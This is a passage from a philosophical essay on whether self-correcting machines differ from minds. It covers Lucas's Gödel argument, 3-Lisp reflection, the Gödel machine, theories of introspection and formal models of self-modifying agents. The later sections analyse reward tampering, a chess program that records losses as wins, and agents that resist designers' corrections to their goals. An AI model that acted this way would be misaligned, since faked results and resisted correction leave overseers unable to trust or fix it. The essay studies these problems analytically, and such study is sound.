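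This machine escapes incompleteness, but its beliefs can be false. Suppose the first sentence on its list is "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem, adding this sentence to it doesn't produce a contradiction, so the machine will never give the sentence up. A reasoner can therefore remove every contradiction it encounters and still hold a false belief forever. This is a problem for anyone who, like Lucas, treats our readiness to drop one of two conflicting claims as the sign of a sound mind.

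So Lucas was broadly right that fallible, self-correcting machines are still subject to Gödelian incompleteness, as long as the sentences they finally retain are 1-consistent. But the result also applies to people. Savelyev imagines the mathematical output of humanity over unlimited time, with majority opinion deciding what humanity asserts and withdraws. He concludes that if this output is 1-consistent and includes Peano arithmetic, then either some processes in the brain can't be computed or there is a true sentence of arithmetic that humanity will never prove.

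He finds it "inconceivable" that humanity's final output would not be 1-consistent, because human knowledge seems to converge on truth. This hope is reasonable but hard to verify, because people can settle on a false view.

Savelyev's work also refutes one argument against mechanism. Even if no program can list the arithmetical sentences that people would finally accept, people could still be machines, because a fixed program that corrects its errors can also end up with a collection that no program can list.

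### Programs that can reach their own interpreter

A running program has a text and a state, which consists of the values it has stored and the work it still has to do. Brian Cantwell Smith's MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), presented 3-Lisp, a programming language that gives programs access to both. Wand and Friedman (1988) explain in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* that Smith used "reflection" to mean a program's knowledge of its own text and of the context in which it runs.

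An interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions of another program. As it runs, it keeps track of the expression it is evaluating, the current values of all names, and what to do next with the result. The interpreter for 3-Lisp is written in 3-Lisp, so in principle it needs another 3-Lisp interpreter to run it, which needs another, and so on without end.

A 3-Lisp program can include reflective procedures, which run one level above the program that calls them, at the same level as the interpreter's code. Suppose a program that calculates averages by dividing a total by a count is given an empty list. Before dividing, it could call a reflective procedure, which receives the expression "total / count", the current values (both 0), and a record of what the program will do next. The procedure can detect that the division would fail, supply a suitable value instead, and let the program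 continue.

Real computers can run 3-Lisp because they don't need to run every level of its tower. Des Rivières and Smith (1984) observe in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* that all the levels except a finite number at the bottom only process the same interpreter code, so the implementation can skip them. When a program calls a reflective procedure, the implementation constructs the data that the interpreter one level up would have had by then, and continues from that level. It drops back down when the reflective work is done. A program can make only finitely many reflective calls in a finite time, so it needs only finitely many levels.

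Des Rivières and Smith implemented 3-Lisp without relying on its reflective features. An ordinary program can therefore provide reflection to the programs it runs.

Each new level consists of the same interpreter text with different data. Lucas might still call each level a new part, but by that standard a mathematician would also gain a new part when she started a fresh sheet of paper to check her working.

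3-Lisp lets a program inspect and change itself, but it doesn't determine which changes are improvements. A reflective procedure can just as easily replace a correct value with a wrong one.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a machine that changes its own software only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Its initial software has two main parts, a problem solver that deals with the outside world and a proof searcher. The software also includes axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software itself, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which defines what counts as success. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

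The proof searcher looks for code that would rewrite the machine's software and for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. The theorem states that running the code now has higher utility than leaving the software as it is. Once the searcher has a proof, the machine runs the code.

The rewriting code may replace any of the software, including the problem solver, the axioms and the proof searcher. It may also change the utility function, if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It can't alter the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

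If the machine keeps its current software, it continues searching, so the target theorem implicitly involves a comparison between the proposed change and everything the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that any change the machine makes is "globally optimal", assuming that the machine's axioms are consistent. He also argues that the design needs no hierarchy of monitors, because a proof that a change is useful must already cover its effects on all later changes.

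"Optimal" here means only that making the change now is better than continuing with this particular searcher, if the axioms describe the world correctly. A false axiom about the environment could lead to a valid proof in favour of a harmful change.

Software can get better without becoming more reflective. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In that environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and so lose the ability to correct itself later.

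Some target theorems should be easy to prove. If a rewrite would double the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to carry out, the machine can prove the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating its exact utility. In general, though, there are several obstacles to proving target theorems.

- **Incompleteness.** Some changes may be improvements even though the axioms are too weak to prove it. The machine has to ignore them.
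- **Undecidability.** By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial property of input-output behaviour. Schmidhuber replies that a machine with a limited lifetime faces only a limited number of events, so results about infinite domains matter less to it.
- **Time and memory.** A proof may exist but be too long for the machine to find or store.

Finding a proof can take an enormous amount of time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tests small proof-generating programs and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time. Suppose there are ten possible instructions, and the program that would find the proof is twenty instructions long. Its share of the search is one part in 10²⁰. Even if that program needs only a thousand steps, the whole search could take about 10²³ steps, or roughly three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber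 proves that the searcher has the best possible order of growth, but this measure ignores constant factors such as 10²⁰. He hopes that the machine will find ways to speed up its own searcher, but it must first prove that they are worthwhile.

A program can test its changes instead of searching for proofs, as current systems that rewrite their own code do. Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm" did this by periodically undoing changes that had not been followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. This method can use improvements that nobody can prove, but past success doesn't guarantee that a change will stay useful.

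### What stays fixed

Even a Gödel machine can't rewrite everything, because its hardware moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule that the software can't change by editing itself. Likewise, the real implementation of 3-Lisp has to run on something outside the tower. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of foundation an "inviolate level". He illustrated it with M. C. Escher's picture of two hands drawing each other, both of which Escher drew.

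A self-modifying program always depends on something it can't change to carry out its modifications, and so does a brain. People can revise their beliefs and methods of reasoning, and learning physically changes the connections between their neurons, but they can't change the physical and chemical laws by which those connections form. If a fixed foundation means that no machine really modifies itself, as a critic might conclude, then people don't really modify themselves either.

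Schmidhuber points out that a Gödel machine might act on the outside world to build itself faster hardware, much as a person might have an operation to correct her eyesight. The machine could then replace its original processor, in which case its fixed foundation would be the laws of physics rather than a particular component.

The more practical concern is that the hardware may be faulty. If a processor occasionally divides incorrectly, a program can catch some of the errors by multiplying the result by the divisor and comparing the product with the original number. This works only if the multiplication and the comparison are reliable. A Gödel machine has a further problem, because its proofs assume that the processor behaves as its axioms describe. Schmidhuber acknowledges that all hardware makes errors, and he suggests a version of the machine whose theorems hold only with a certain probability.

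A critic who says that a machine never truly changes itself, because its underlying rules stay the same, must also reject Lucas's claim that self-correction makes it a different machine.

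## Does self-knowledge need an inner monitor?

The spelling program tests its rules with a separate routine, whereas Lucas thought that a conscious mind could criticise itself without one. Philosophers of mind who study self-knowledge, a person's knowledge of her own thoughts, desires and feelings, have long argued about whether the mind needs such a component, for reasons unrelated to Gödel.

Suppose a teacher judges an essay weak on Monday and gives it a low mark. On Tuesday she realises that she judged it harshly because its author had been rude to her, and she raises the mark. She has found out what she thought on Monday, why she thought it, and that the essay is better than she thought. A theory of self-knowledge may explain one of these discoveries without explaining the others.

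### Theories with a monitor

In the seventeenth century John Locke called our knowledge of our own minds a kind of "internal Sense". The philosopher David Armstrong later proposed a mechanism for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) explains, he described introspection as a "self-scanning process" that takes mental states as input and produces representations of them. The teacher's annoyance causes her to believe that she is annoyed, much as the sight of rain causes her to believe that it is raining. She doesn't have to know anything about the scanner, as long as it is reliable. Armstrong accepted that someone's scanner could in principle respond to another person's mind, which would be a kind of telepathy.

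If the scanner and the states it scans are distinct, either can fail while the other works. This fits the fact that irritated people often sincerely deny being irritated. The encyclopedia gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but falsely believes that she doesn't because her therapist told her so. The example shows that a mind can work without an accurate view of itself, but it doesn't show that accurate views come from a scanner.

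Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, propose a more detailed design. They use the label "Belief Box" for the functional role that all of a person's beliefs share, without suggesting that beliefs sit in one place in the brain. A monitoring mechanism copies a belief from the box, inserts the copy into "I believe that ___", and puts the result back in the box. Similar mechanisms handle desires and intentions. They say that such a device would be trivial to build, and they suppose that it is innate.

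Nichols and Stich argue mainly against the view that we work out our own mental states by applying a psychological theory to our own behaviour. People can accurately report what they are thinking while sitting still. Participants in one experiment they cite had to say whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. Afterwards they reported running through strings of letters in their heads, and their response times correlated with the number of letters they reported. They could hardly have learned this from their outward behaviour alone. Nichols and Stich add that if the theory also had access to the contents of the Belief Box, the theory would be unnecessary.

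On Monday the teacher's monitoring mechanism can give her the belief "I believe that the essay is weak". She can't learn from it that annoyance produced this judgement, because Nichols and Stich assign all reasoning about the causes of mental states to the theory of mind, the body of knowledge we also use to understand other people. She also can't learn from it that the judgement is wrong, since the mechanism copies false beliefs as readily as true ones. Other processes must criticise the judgement, using the belief that the monitor produces.

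Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described a monitor that intervenes. In *B-Brains*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, an A-brain deals with the outside world, and a B-brain is connected to the A-brain as the A-brain is connected to the world. If A keeps repeating itself, B makes it do something else. If A is occupied with too much detail, B makes it take a higher-level view. Slides in the MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015) describe two more of Minsky's devices. A suppressor waits for a bad idea to occur and blocks the action it would lead to, while a censor intercepts the states of mind that usually lead to the idea.

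A B-brain might hold back the teacher's low mark because harsh marks written in anger have caused trouble before. The B-brain could do this without understanding the essay, and the teacher might never learn that she was biased. Her mind would have corrected its output without her gaining any self-knowledge.

### Looking at the world instead

Gareth Evans pointed out that we often answer questions about our beliefs without looking inward. *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (Gertler, 2011) starts from a passage in which he considers someone who is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war. To answer, she attends to the same facts she would consider if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because she looks through the belief to its subject matter.

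Alex Byrne turns this observation into a rule of inference, from "p" to "I believe that p". Anyone who follows the rule reaches a true conclusion, because nobody can reason from a premise without believing it. The rule looks like a bad one only because any given person has no beliefs about most facts. It works even when p is false. A teacher who wrongly thinks the essay is weak, and infers that she believes it is weak, is right about what she believes.

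Byrne's account needs no component that takes beliefs as its input. The teacher reasons from the premise that the essay is weak to the conclusion that they believe it is weak, using only their ordinary capacity for inference. Matthew Boyle objects that this inference would not seem reasonable to the person making it, because the weakness of an essay is not evidence about anyone's mind. Markos Valaris adds that we can make genuine inferences from suppositions, but can't apply Byrne's rule to them. If I merely suppose that it is raining, I can't conclude under that supposition that I believe it. Byrne relies on the fact that beliefs formed by the rule could not easily have been false. This seems a good defence of their accuracy, but it doesn't answer Boyle's objection.

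The transparency method is less helpful when the teacher wants to know what she thought on Monday. If she asks on Tuesday whether she believes the essay is weak, she rereads it, finds it good, and concludes that she believes it is good. She has corrected her judgement, but the method has given her a new belief instead of the one she wanted to examine, a general difficulty that Nishi Shah and David Velleman raised in 2005. The teacher needs memory to recover Monday's judgement. If she is still annoyed on Tuesday, the second reading may also be as unfair as the first.

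### Shoemaker's self-blind man

Sydney Shoemaker argued that theories like Armstrong's make self-knowledge too easy to lose. If we perceive our own minds through something like a sense, then a person could lack that sense while remaining perfectly rational. Such a person, whom Shoemaker called self-blind, would have beliefs and pains and understand what beliefs and pains are, but could learn about his own only by observing himself from outside.

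Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) trace the argument using Shoemaker's example of George. George is rational, so he sees that it is wrong to assert something while denying that he believes it, and he won't give himself away by saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it is". If asked whether he believes it is raining, he can see that he ought to say yes whenever he would say yes to "Is it raining?" George then behaves in every way like someone who knows his own beliefs, and Shoemaker concludes that he does know them. In his view, a rational being who has the concept of belief and believes something thereby also believes that he believes it.

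Shoemaker's conclusion doesn't follow from the example as directly as he needs. George answers the question about his belief by answering the question about the rain, which is Evans's method. He may have self-knowledge because he uses a procedure that any rational person could discover. If so, the belief and his knowledge of it would still be two states. Amy Kind also replied that even if every rational being has self-knowledge, an inner sense might be how rational beings get it.

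According to another set of MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) notes, Shoemaker also argued that rational people revise their attitudes to remove inconsistencies, and that they can't do this rationally without knowing what their attitudes are. One objection is that the revision could be automatic, as when the spelling program adds an exception to its table. The reply in the notes is that some steps we take to settle a conflict make sense only if we know about the conflict. If the teacher asks a colleague to mark the essay again, she does so because she believes that her own judgements disagree or may be unfair. This seems right about asking the colleague, but much other revision is automatic and needs no self-knowledge.

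### Burge on critical reasoning

Tyler Burge starts from critical reasoning, in which a person evaluates her own reasons as reasons. If the teacher discovers that a colleague marked an essay out of spite, she has grounds for thinking that his mark is wrong. Her discovery doesn't by itself give him a reason, from his own point of view, to change it, because he may be unaware of what she has found. If she discovers the same thing about herself, she immediately has a reason to change her own mark. *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* quotes Burge as writing that this reason applies "within the point of view of the reviewed material". The judgement under review and the review therefore belong to one point of view.

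Burge concludes that critical reasoning can't rest entirely on inner observation. An observer can make a brute error, a mistake that isn't due to any carelessness or malfunction on her part, such as taking a perfect imitation for the real thing. If our knowledge of our own beliefs were always open to such errors, someone reviewing her own beliefs might find fault with one she didn't have. Burge holds that we are entitled to our judgements about our own beliefs because critical reasoning depends on those judgements.

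Sorgiovanni, in *The Agential Point of View*, defends this direct connection between the reviewing and reviewed perspectives, but thinks Burge needs a fuller account of self-knowledge to support it. Christopher Peacocke raised a dilemma that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* compares to the one in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Either we are entitled to these judgements because critical reasoning uses them, or critical reasoning can use them because we are already entitled to them. The second answer is more natural, and it means the entitlement must come from something other than the judgements' role in critical reasoning.

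Critical reasoning also seems possible despite some brute error. A mathematician who checks a long calculation on paper relies on her eyesight and memory. Both can mislead her through no fault of her own, but she still counts as criticising her own work.

Burge's requirement concerns how a monitor connects to the rest of the mind more than whether there is one. In the spelling program, the dictionary's findings never affect the faulty rule. Nichols and Stich's mechanism puts its results in the same Belief Box as the original judgement, where one reasoning process can use both. Burge would say that this causal link still doesn't give the person a reason. But a mind with such a monitor could at least act on the monitor's findings without first persuading another agent.

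### The faculty that interprets other people

Peter Carruthers agrees with Armstrong that self-knowledge comes from a mechanism distinct from the one that formed the judgement, but he denies that we have a mechanism devoted to watching ourselves. He argues in *How we know our own minds* (2009) that we learn about our own attitudes with the same faculty we use to interpret other people. This faculty works from sensory information. In our own case that includes bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech, so we usually have more evidence about ourselves than about others. Carruthers thinks the faculty evolved for social purposes and that people later began using it on themselves.

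On Carruthers's account, the teacher remembers the tightness in her stomach when she saw the student's name and the words "serves him right" going through her head as she wrote the mark. She concludes that she was being spiteful, as a colleague with the same evidence would. This is the most convincing account of how she discovers the bias. Nichols and Stich agree that she has to reason about causes to discover it, but they disagree with Carruthers about how she makes the simpler discovery that she judged the essay weak.

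Both sides appeal to mistakes that people make about themselves. In one study that Nichols and Stich discuss, people were given a dummy pill and told that it would cause palpitations. This made them willing to tolerate stronger electric shocks, but most denied that the pill had affected their behavior. Nichols and Stich reply that these people were wrong about why they behaved as they did, which is a failure of their theory of mind, not of the monitoring mechanism. In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), Carruthers answers that people also attribute thoughts to themselves that they almost certainly never had. He argues that to explain those cases, his opponents have to admit that we sometimes know our thoughts by monitoring and sometimes only interpret ourselves, and that we can't tell from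 the inside which we are doing.

Nichols and Stich accept that the theory of mind can also produce beliefs of the form "I believe that p", and that these may conflict with what the monitoring mechanism produces. They don't say which would prevail. This makes their theory hard to refute, because they can attribute accurate reports to the monitor and inaccurate ones to the theory of mind. Carruthers's theory is simpler, but he has to explain how people report silent thoughts so accurately, and his answer depends on those thoughts leaving enough traces in imagery and inner speech.

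### Who monitors the monitor?

If a mind needs a monitor to know what it is doing, it may seem to need a second monitor to know what the first is doing, and so on without end. Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) uses two such arguments against the picture of the mind as a private theatre with its owner in the audience.

If a process counts as mental only when the person is conscious of it, then someone who draws a conclusion must be conscious of drawing it. That consciousness is also mental, so she must be conscious of it too, and every thought is wrapped in infinitely many "onion-skins" of consciousness. If the layers instead stop somewhere, she isn't conscious of the outermost one, and consciousness can't be what makes a process mental.

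Ryle argues that attention limits introspection. To watch herself solving a puzzle, a person has to attend to both the puzzle and the solving of it. To watch herself watching, she has to attend to a third thing. There must be some limit to how many things anyone can attend to at once, so there are acts of introspection that nobody can introspect. A person who knows about those acts must know about them in some other way, and Ryle asks why she shouldn't know about the rest of her mind in that way too.

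Both arguments work against someone who believes that all mental activity is observed, but Armstrong can deny that it is. A scanner can work without being scanned, just as a thermometer can be accurate without a second thermometer. However, nothing inside the system will detect a fault in a scanner that nothing scans.

Nichols and Stich's mechanism can also produce several levels of beliefs about beliefs without any additional parts. Because it returns its results to the Belief Box, it can copy "I believe that the essay is weak" and produce "I believe that I believe that the essay is weak". It can repeat this indefinitely, which Lucas thought distinctive of conscious beings. Byrne's rule works in the same way, with each conclusion serving as the next premise.

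These repetitions do not check the mechanism. If it drops the word "not" from every belief it copies, it will turn the teacher's belief that the essay is not weak into the belief that she believes it is weak. Another pass will produce the belief that she believes that she believes it is weak, which contains the same mistake. To find the fault, she needs other evidence, such as the high mark she has just given the essay.

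Boyle holds that a person who consciously believes something is already tacitly aware of believing it. This awareness is an aspect of the belief rather than a separate state about it, so the regress never starts. But such awareness seems unable to conflict with the belief, so the teacher still needs some further act to find out that her judgement was unfair.

### Ryle on commenting on oneself

For Ryle, reflecting on one's own action takes a further act but no second agent. He called an action "higher order" if describing it requires mentioning another action, as with reporting, mocking, reviewing or forgiving what someone did. Children first meet these actions with other people, when adults scold them and they tease each other. Later they learn to direct them at themselves, and can catch themselves in a lie or give themselves orders. A teacher who criticises her own marking uses the same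 skill she would use to criticise a colleague's.

Ryle rejected the idea that a person is really a "team of persons", with a critic supervising a culprit. Part of what we mean by calling someone a person is that she can catch herself daydreaming. If we divide her into two persons to explain this ability, we have to explain it again in the one who does the catching.

Ryle also thought that self-criticism always leaves something out. In *The Concept of Mind*, he describes a singing-master who mocks a pupil's notes by exaggerating them, then tries to do the same to his own singing, including the notes of his self-mockery. He never gets beyond the first word of the song, because each imitation is another noise he has yet to mimic. Similarly, if a diarist tries to record everything she does, her last entry doesn't record the writing of that entry. Ryle writes that self-commentary is "logically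 condemned to eternal penultimacy", since each comment can be covered by a later one but the latest is always left out.

Ryle states this too strongly. A description can apply to itself, even though a parody of a note can't be the note it parodies. "Every sentence in this diary is in English" covers its own sentence, a self-printing program prints its whole text, and Descartes's thought "I am thinking" is true of the act of thinking it. But a comment can't provide an independent check on itself. If the teacher writes "All my judgements this week were spiteful, including this one", her comment covers her latest judgement but gives her no new reason to trust or distrust it.

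Ryle's account supports Lucas's view that no extra part is needed, since the same person does both the marking and the criticising. It is harder to reconcile with Lucas's claim that the mind is "already complete", because on Tuesday the teacher's assessment of her own performance does not cover itself, and she would need another act to assess it.

Lucas could reply that a mind is complete if it can eventually consider anything it does. Ryle would agree that a mind can eventually comment on any of its acts. But a short program can be complete in this sense too. It could log each thing it does, including each log entry it writes, though it would always be one entry behind, like the diarist. It would need more storage over time, but no new component or change to its instructions.

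Ryle's gap still differs from Gödel's in that, given unlimited time, the diarist would eventually discuss every entry, whereas a machine with a Gödelizing operator always leaves some sentence unproved. Ryle therefore gives us no reason to think that a mind has a Gödel sentence. His account counts against Lucas because it shows that a simple machine can consider each of its performances in turn, an ability Lucas treats as special to minds.

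### How self-examination should break down

The theories make different predictions about what people lose when self-examination fails, and later experiments on people and animals test some of them. Nichols and Stich predict that damage can affect self-monitoring and the understanding of other people separately. They suggest that autistic people have a weak theory of mind with an intact monitor, and that certain symptoms of schizophrenia involve the reverse. Their evidence on autism is slight. It includes a study in which three adults with Asperger's syndrome wrote down what they were experiencing whenever a beeper sounded. One reported nothing at the beeps, although he could discuss his current experience in interviews. The psychologists who took part in the study had interpreted its results as favouring the opposite theory.

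If Carruthers is right, nobody should lose the ability to identify her own attitudes while remaining fully able to interpret other people from comparable evidence. Our mistakes about ourselves should also resemble our mistakes about others. A person with misleading inner speech or bodily feelings should confidently misread her own attitudes.

Minsky's design suggests that damage to the B-brain would impair control. Someone with this damage might perform each step of a task correctly but keep repeating the task or get lost in its details. She might still be able to say accurately what she believed.

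If Byrne is right, people should be most reliable about what they believe now and less reliable about what they believed before they considered the question. They should also have more trouble identifying their wants and half-held opinions, because it is less obvious which facts about the world to consult. Someone who can reason about the weather and understands what belief is should have no special difficulty saying what she believes about the weather.

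Ryle thought that people have no special faculty for examining themselves, so self-examination should go wrong through carelessness, prejudice or lack of evidence, just as the examination of other people does. He added, following Hume, that people cannot calmly observe their own panic or fury while it lasts and have to examine it afterwards. For example, a teacher is more likely to recognise her spite the next day than while she feels it.

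Shoemaker predicts that a person who can't tell what she believes will also be irrational in some other way, perhaps by contradicting herself or being unable to cooperate with others. His prediction is hard to test because almost everyone is irrational in some respect, so a defender can always attribute apparent self-blindness to that irrationality. Burge emphasizes a failure in which a person correctly identifies her belief and finds it baseless, but treats this as a fact about someone else. Kate might one day accept a better therapist's view that she believes she is worthless, and agree that the belief is absurd, without seeing that she now has a reason to give it up.

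## When does a corrected system count as a different one?

Lucas holds that a machine becomes a different machine once it takes its own performance into account. Whether he is right depends on what makes a machine the same machine over time. Several standards exist for this, and they often lead to different answers.

### A chess program that learns from its losses

Suppose a chess program chooses moves by looking a few moves ahead and adding up the value of the pieces each side would have left. It reads the values from a table that gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop 3, a knight 3 and a pawn 1. After each loss, it subtracts 0.1 points from the value of any kind of piece it had more of than its opponent at the end. On Monday it loses with an extra knight on the board, so it lowers the knight's value to 2.9. On Tuesday it declines to exchange a bishop for an enemy knight, which it was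 willing to do before the loss.

If we identify the program by its source code, and the table is in a separate file, it is the same program on both days. But if the programmer had written the values into the code and had the program edit them there, the code would be different, even though the program would have made the same moves in every game. By this standard, whether it is the same program can depend on where the programmer stored the values.

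Logicians can also identify a formal system by its theorems. Adding an axiom that the system could already prove leaves it the same system, while adding its Gödel sentence, which it can't prove, makes it a different one. The chess program's closest equivalent to theorems is a list of sentences such as "in this position, the best move is to take the knight". That list changes on Tuesday, so by this standard the program becomes a different one.

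Judged by input-output behaviour, whether the corrected program is a different one depends on what counts as input. If the input is only the position on the board, the behaviour has changed. If the input also includes the record of all games so far, Monday's loss is part of Tuesday's input, and the program computes the same fixed function on both days.

The program's goal seems the same, since it still plays to win and changed the table only because it lost. Someone who treats the table as a statement of the program's goal would say the goal had shifted slightly.

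Finally, Tuesday's program developed out of Monday's through its own operation, so it is the same program by the standard of causal continuity. This standard suits people better than programs. *Mortal Machines* (2025) discusses what mortality could mean for computational processes that people can copy, pause, reset or erase. If someone copies the chess program on Monday night and the copies lose different games on Tuesday, each copy continues Monday's program. But the copies now differ from each other, so they can't both be the same program as Monday's.

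Other changes divide the standards in other ways.

| Change | Source code | Moves in a given position | Goal | Causal continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program rewrites its search to find the same moves in half the time. | Different | Same | Same | Unbroken |
| The program alters its scoring routine to record every game as a win. | Different | Same, but the table will never change again | Different | Unbroken |
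| On Wednesday the owner restores Monday morning's backup. | Same | Different from Tuesday's | Same | Broken, because Tuesday's program had no part in producing this one |

### One program with memory, or a series of programs

The chess program has an engine, E, which takes a table T and a position x and produces a move, E(T, x). We can describe E as a single program that keeps T in its memory and updates it, or we can count E with each table as a separate program. The routine s from Kleene's proof, which fixes one input of a program in advance, turns E and Monday's table into a program whose only input is a position. With Tuesday's table, it produces another program.

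We can also turn any series of programs into one program with memory. Suppose that after each loss a program writes an entirely new program, with a new search method and no table, and hands control to it. Let U be an interpreter, so that U(p, x) = p(x) for any program text p and input x. We can then build a program that does the following.

1. It stores the text of the current chess program as data.
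2. It uses U to run this text on the position.
3. If the text produces a new text after a loss, it stores the new one in place of the old.

This program makes the same moves as the series, and its own code never changes. If a human programmer writes the new texts, we can treat her typing as further input.

We can always describe a corrected system either as the same program with different data or as a new program, but either description becomes useless if we take it far enough. If we count every change as a change of data, a laptop runs only one program in its whole life, because its processor repeats a fixed cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions. A chess program and a word processor would just be different contents of its memory. If we count every change as a new program, a program becomes a new one every time it stores a number.

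In practice, people choose a description of the system that suits what they want to know. We need Tuesday's table to predict Tuesday's moves, and the rule for changing the table to predict what it will look like after the next loss.

### One standard for minds and machines

Lucas identifies a machine by its axioms and rules but a mind by its continuity. If we use the same standard for both, the contrast between them disappears.

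Judged by continuity, the logicians who gave up naive set theory remained the same minds, and a machine that replaces its axioms remains the same machine. Both become different if the standard is which axioms they accept. Using Turing's complete rules as the standard could separate the two cases, since Lucas denies that a mind has such rules, but the corrected machine would still be the same one.

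The best reply on Lucas's behalf is that the mechanist must name one definite machine and stay with it. If Lucas produces a sentence that this machine cannot, the mechanist may not answer that the machine has since acquired it. Suppose someone claims that an anonymous chess player is the program that values knights at 3. If the player turns out to value them at 2.9, that person can't claim to have meant the program with that value. Lucas doesn't have to describe himself in the same way, because he hasn't put forward a specification to be tested. On this view, he holds machines to a stricter standard because of what the mechanist is claiming, not because he favours minds.

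This demand is fair, but the mechanist can meet it by naming the complete program, including its learning rules. Someone who said from the start that the anonymous player starts by valuing knights at 3 and lowers values after losses has named one definite machine, and doesn't have to change their claim when the value falls to 2.9. Lucas can still look for a sentence that the complete program will never produce. But he can't also say that the program becomes a different machine when it learns, because he has required the mechanist to stay with one machine.

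### How formal models draw the line

Researchers who study self-modifying agents mathematically have to decide what counts as a modification. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) consider agents that can change their own code. These agents are based on AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. Orseau and Ring use a scenario called the Simpleton Gambit to discuss whether an agent would change its code to its own detriment.

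In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau treat an agent as "entirely defined by its code". The code receives the history of actions and observations as input, so an agent can learn without becoming a different agent. This separation of code from memory is an idealisation. Orseau and Ring point out elsewhere that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can modify that memory.

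The companion paper describes a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. In one environment, an action deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. The agent loses utility only while the program is missing, although the restored program might be a new agent by a strict standard of causal continuity.

Ring and Orseau also argue that an ideal reward-maximising agent would behave like the survival agent if it could tamper with its own reward signal. Once it had set the signal to the maximum, it would only need to protect the code that kept it there. But they reach this result by assuming that the only alternative to the agent's present code is a "simpleton" that sets the signal to zero. If other programs could also keep the signal at the maximum, the agent could switch to one of them without losing any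 reward, so it would have a reason to preserve what its code does but not the code itself.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) identify an agent by its policy, a function from its whole history of actions and observations to its next action. They note that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning follow a single policy, even though their actions in a given state change as they learn. By this criterion, our chess program doesn't modify itself when it lowers the knight's value.

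One model of self-modification divides each action into two parts. One part affects the world, and the other names the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that keeps naming its present policy never modifies itself. The names could be program texts, which an interpreter turns into policies. Some policies must lack names, because a policy is a function whose outputs include names, and there are always more such functions than names.

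Even here, we could treat the whole series of policies as one fixed function from observations to actions in the world, because the first policy and the observations together determine which policies follow and what each of them does. Whether a change counts as learning or self-modification depends on which actions the modeller treats as naming a policy.

In their second model, the agent chooses its next utility function, which represents its goal. Its policy then changes too, because it acts for the new goal. The distinction between changing a policy and changing a goal is also not entirely firm. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for an agent that can't modify itself, any policy is optimal for a utility function that gives the maximum utility whenever the latest action agrees with that policy. The mathematics therefore allows us to say that on Tuesday the chess program acquired the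 goal of making exactly the moves its new table recommends, but this description doesn't explain why the program changed.

The difference between a policy and a goal matters more when an agent evaluates a change in advance. In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by typing a command, with one that assigns 1 to every situation. Suppose each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, and playing normally earns an average reward of 0.5 per step. The altered agent would have no reason to play well and would earn 0.1.

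- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It values the change at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10, and honest play at 5, so it types the command.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now. It expects 5 either way, so it may make the change by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its altered self would act. It expects only about 1 from the change, so it refuses.

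Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy the agent actually adopts will also be optimal for the original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain, and Everitt and colleagues remove this condition. Under the theorem, the agent can rewrite its code as long as it still serves its original goal equally well. The theorem doesn't rule out altering the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. It also assumes perfect rationality, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails for agents with limited rationality.

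Preserving the goal also makes it harder to correct a goal that the designers specified wrongly. A realistic agent will resist their attempts to replace the goal, because it expects a corrected version of itself to do worse at achieving the original one.

### Systems that can change every part of themselves

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that sufficiently thorough self-modification undermines a system's identity. We can describe a change as happening to one system only if it leaves some structure unchanged. In our chess program, the code stays the same when the table changes, and the goal can stay the same when the code changes. Perrier is concerned with systems that can change any structure we choose for identifying them.

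The formal argument represents a system's states as vectors and uses three operations on them. U updates the system, D labels its separate parts, and R is the system's representation of itself, built from D. A criterion of identity is a projection Π, which picks out the part of the state that has to persist. U preserves the criterion if UΠ = ΠU, meaning that applying the projection before the update gives the same result as applying it after.

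Self-modification is weak if some non-trivial Π commutes in this way with U, D and R. It is strong if U doesn't commute with the projection onto any of the separate parts. Perrier concludes that strong self-modification in general leaves no unconditional criterion of identity, and that superintelligence as people usually define it would involve strong self-modification.

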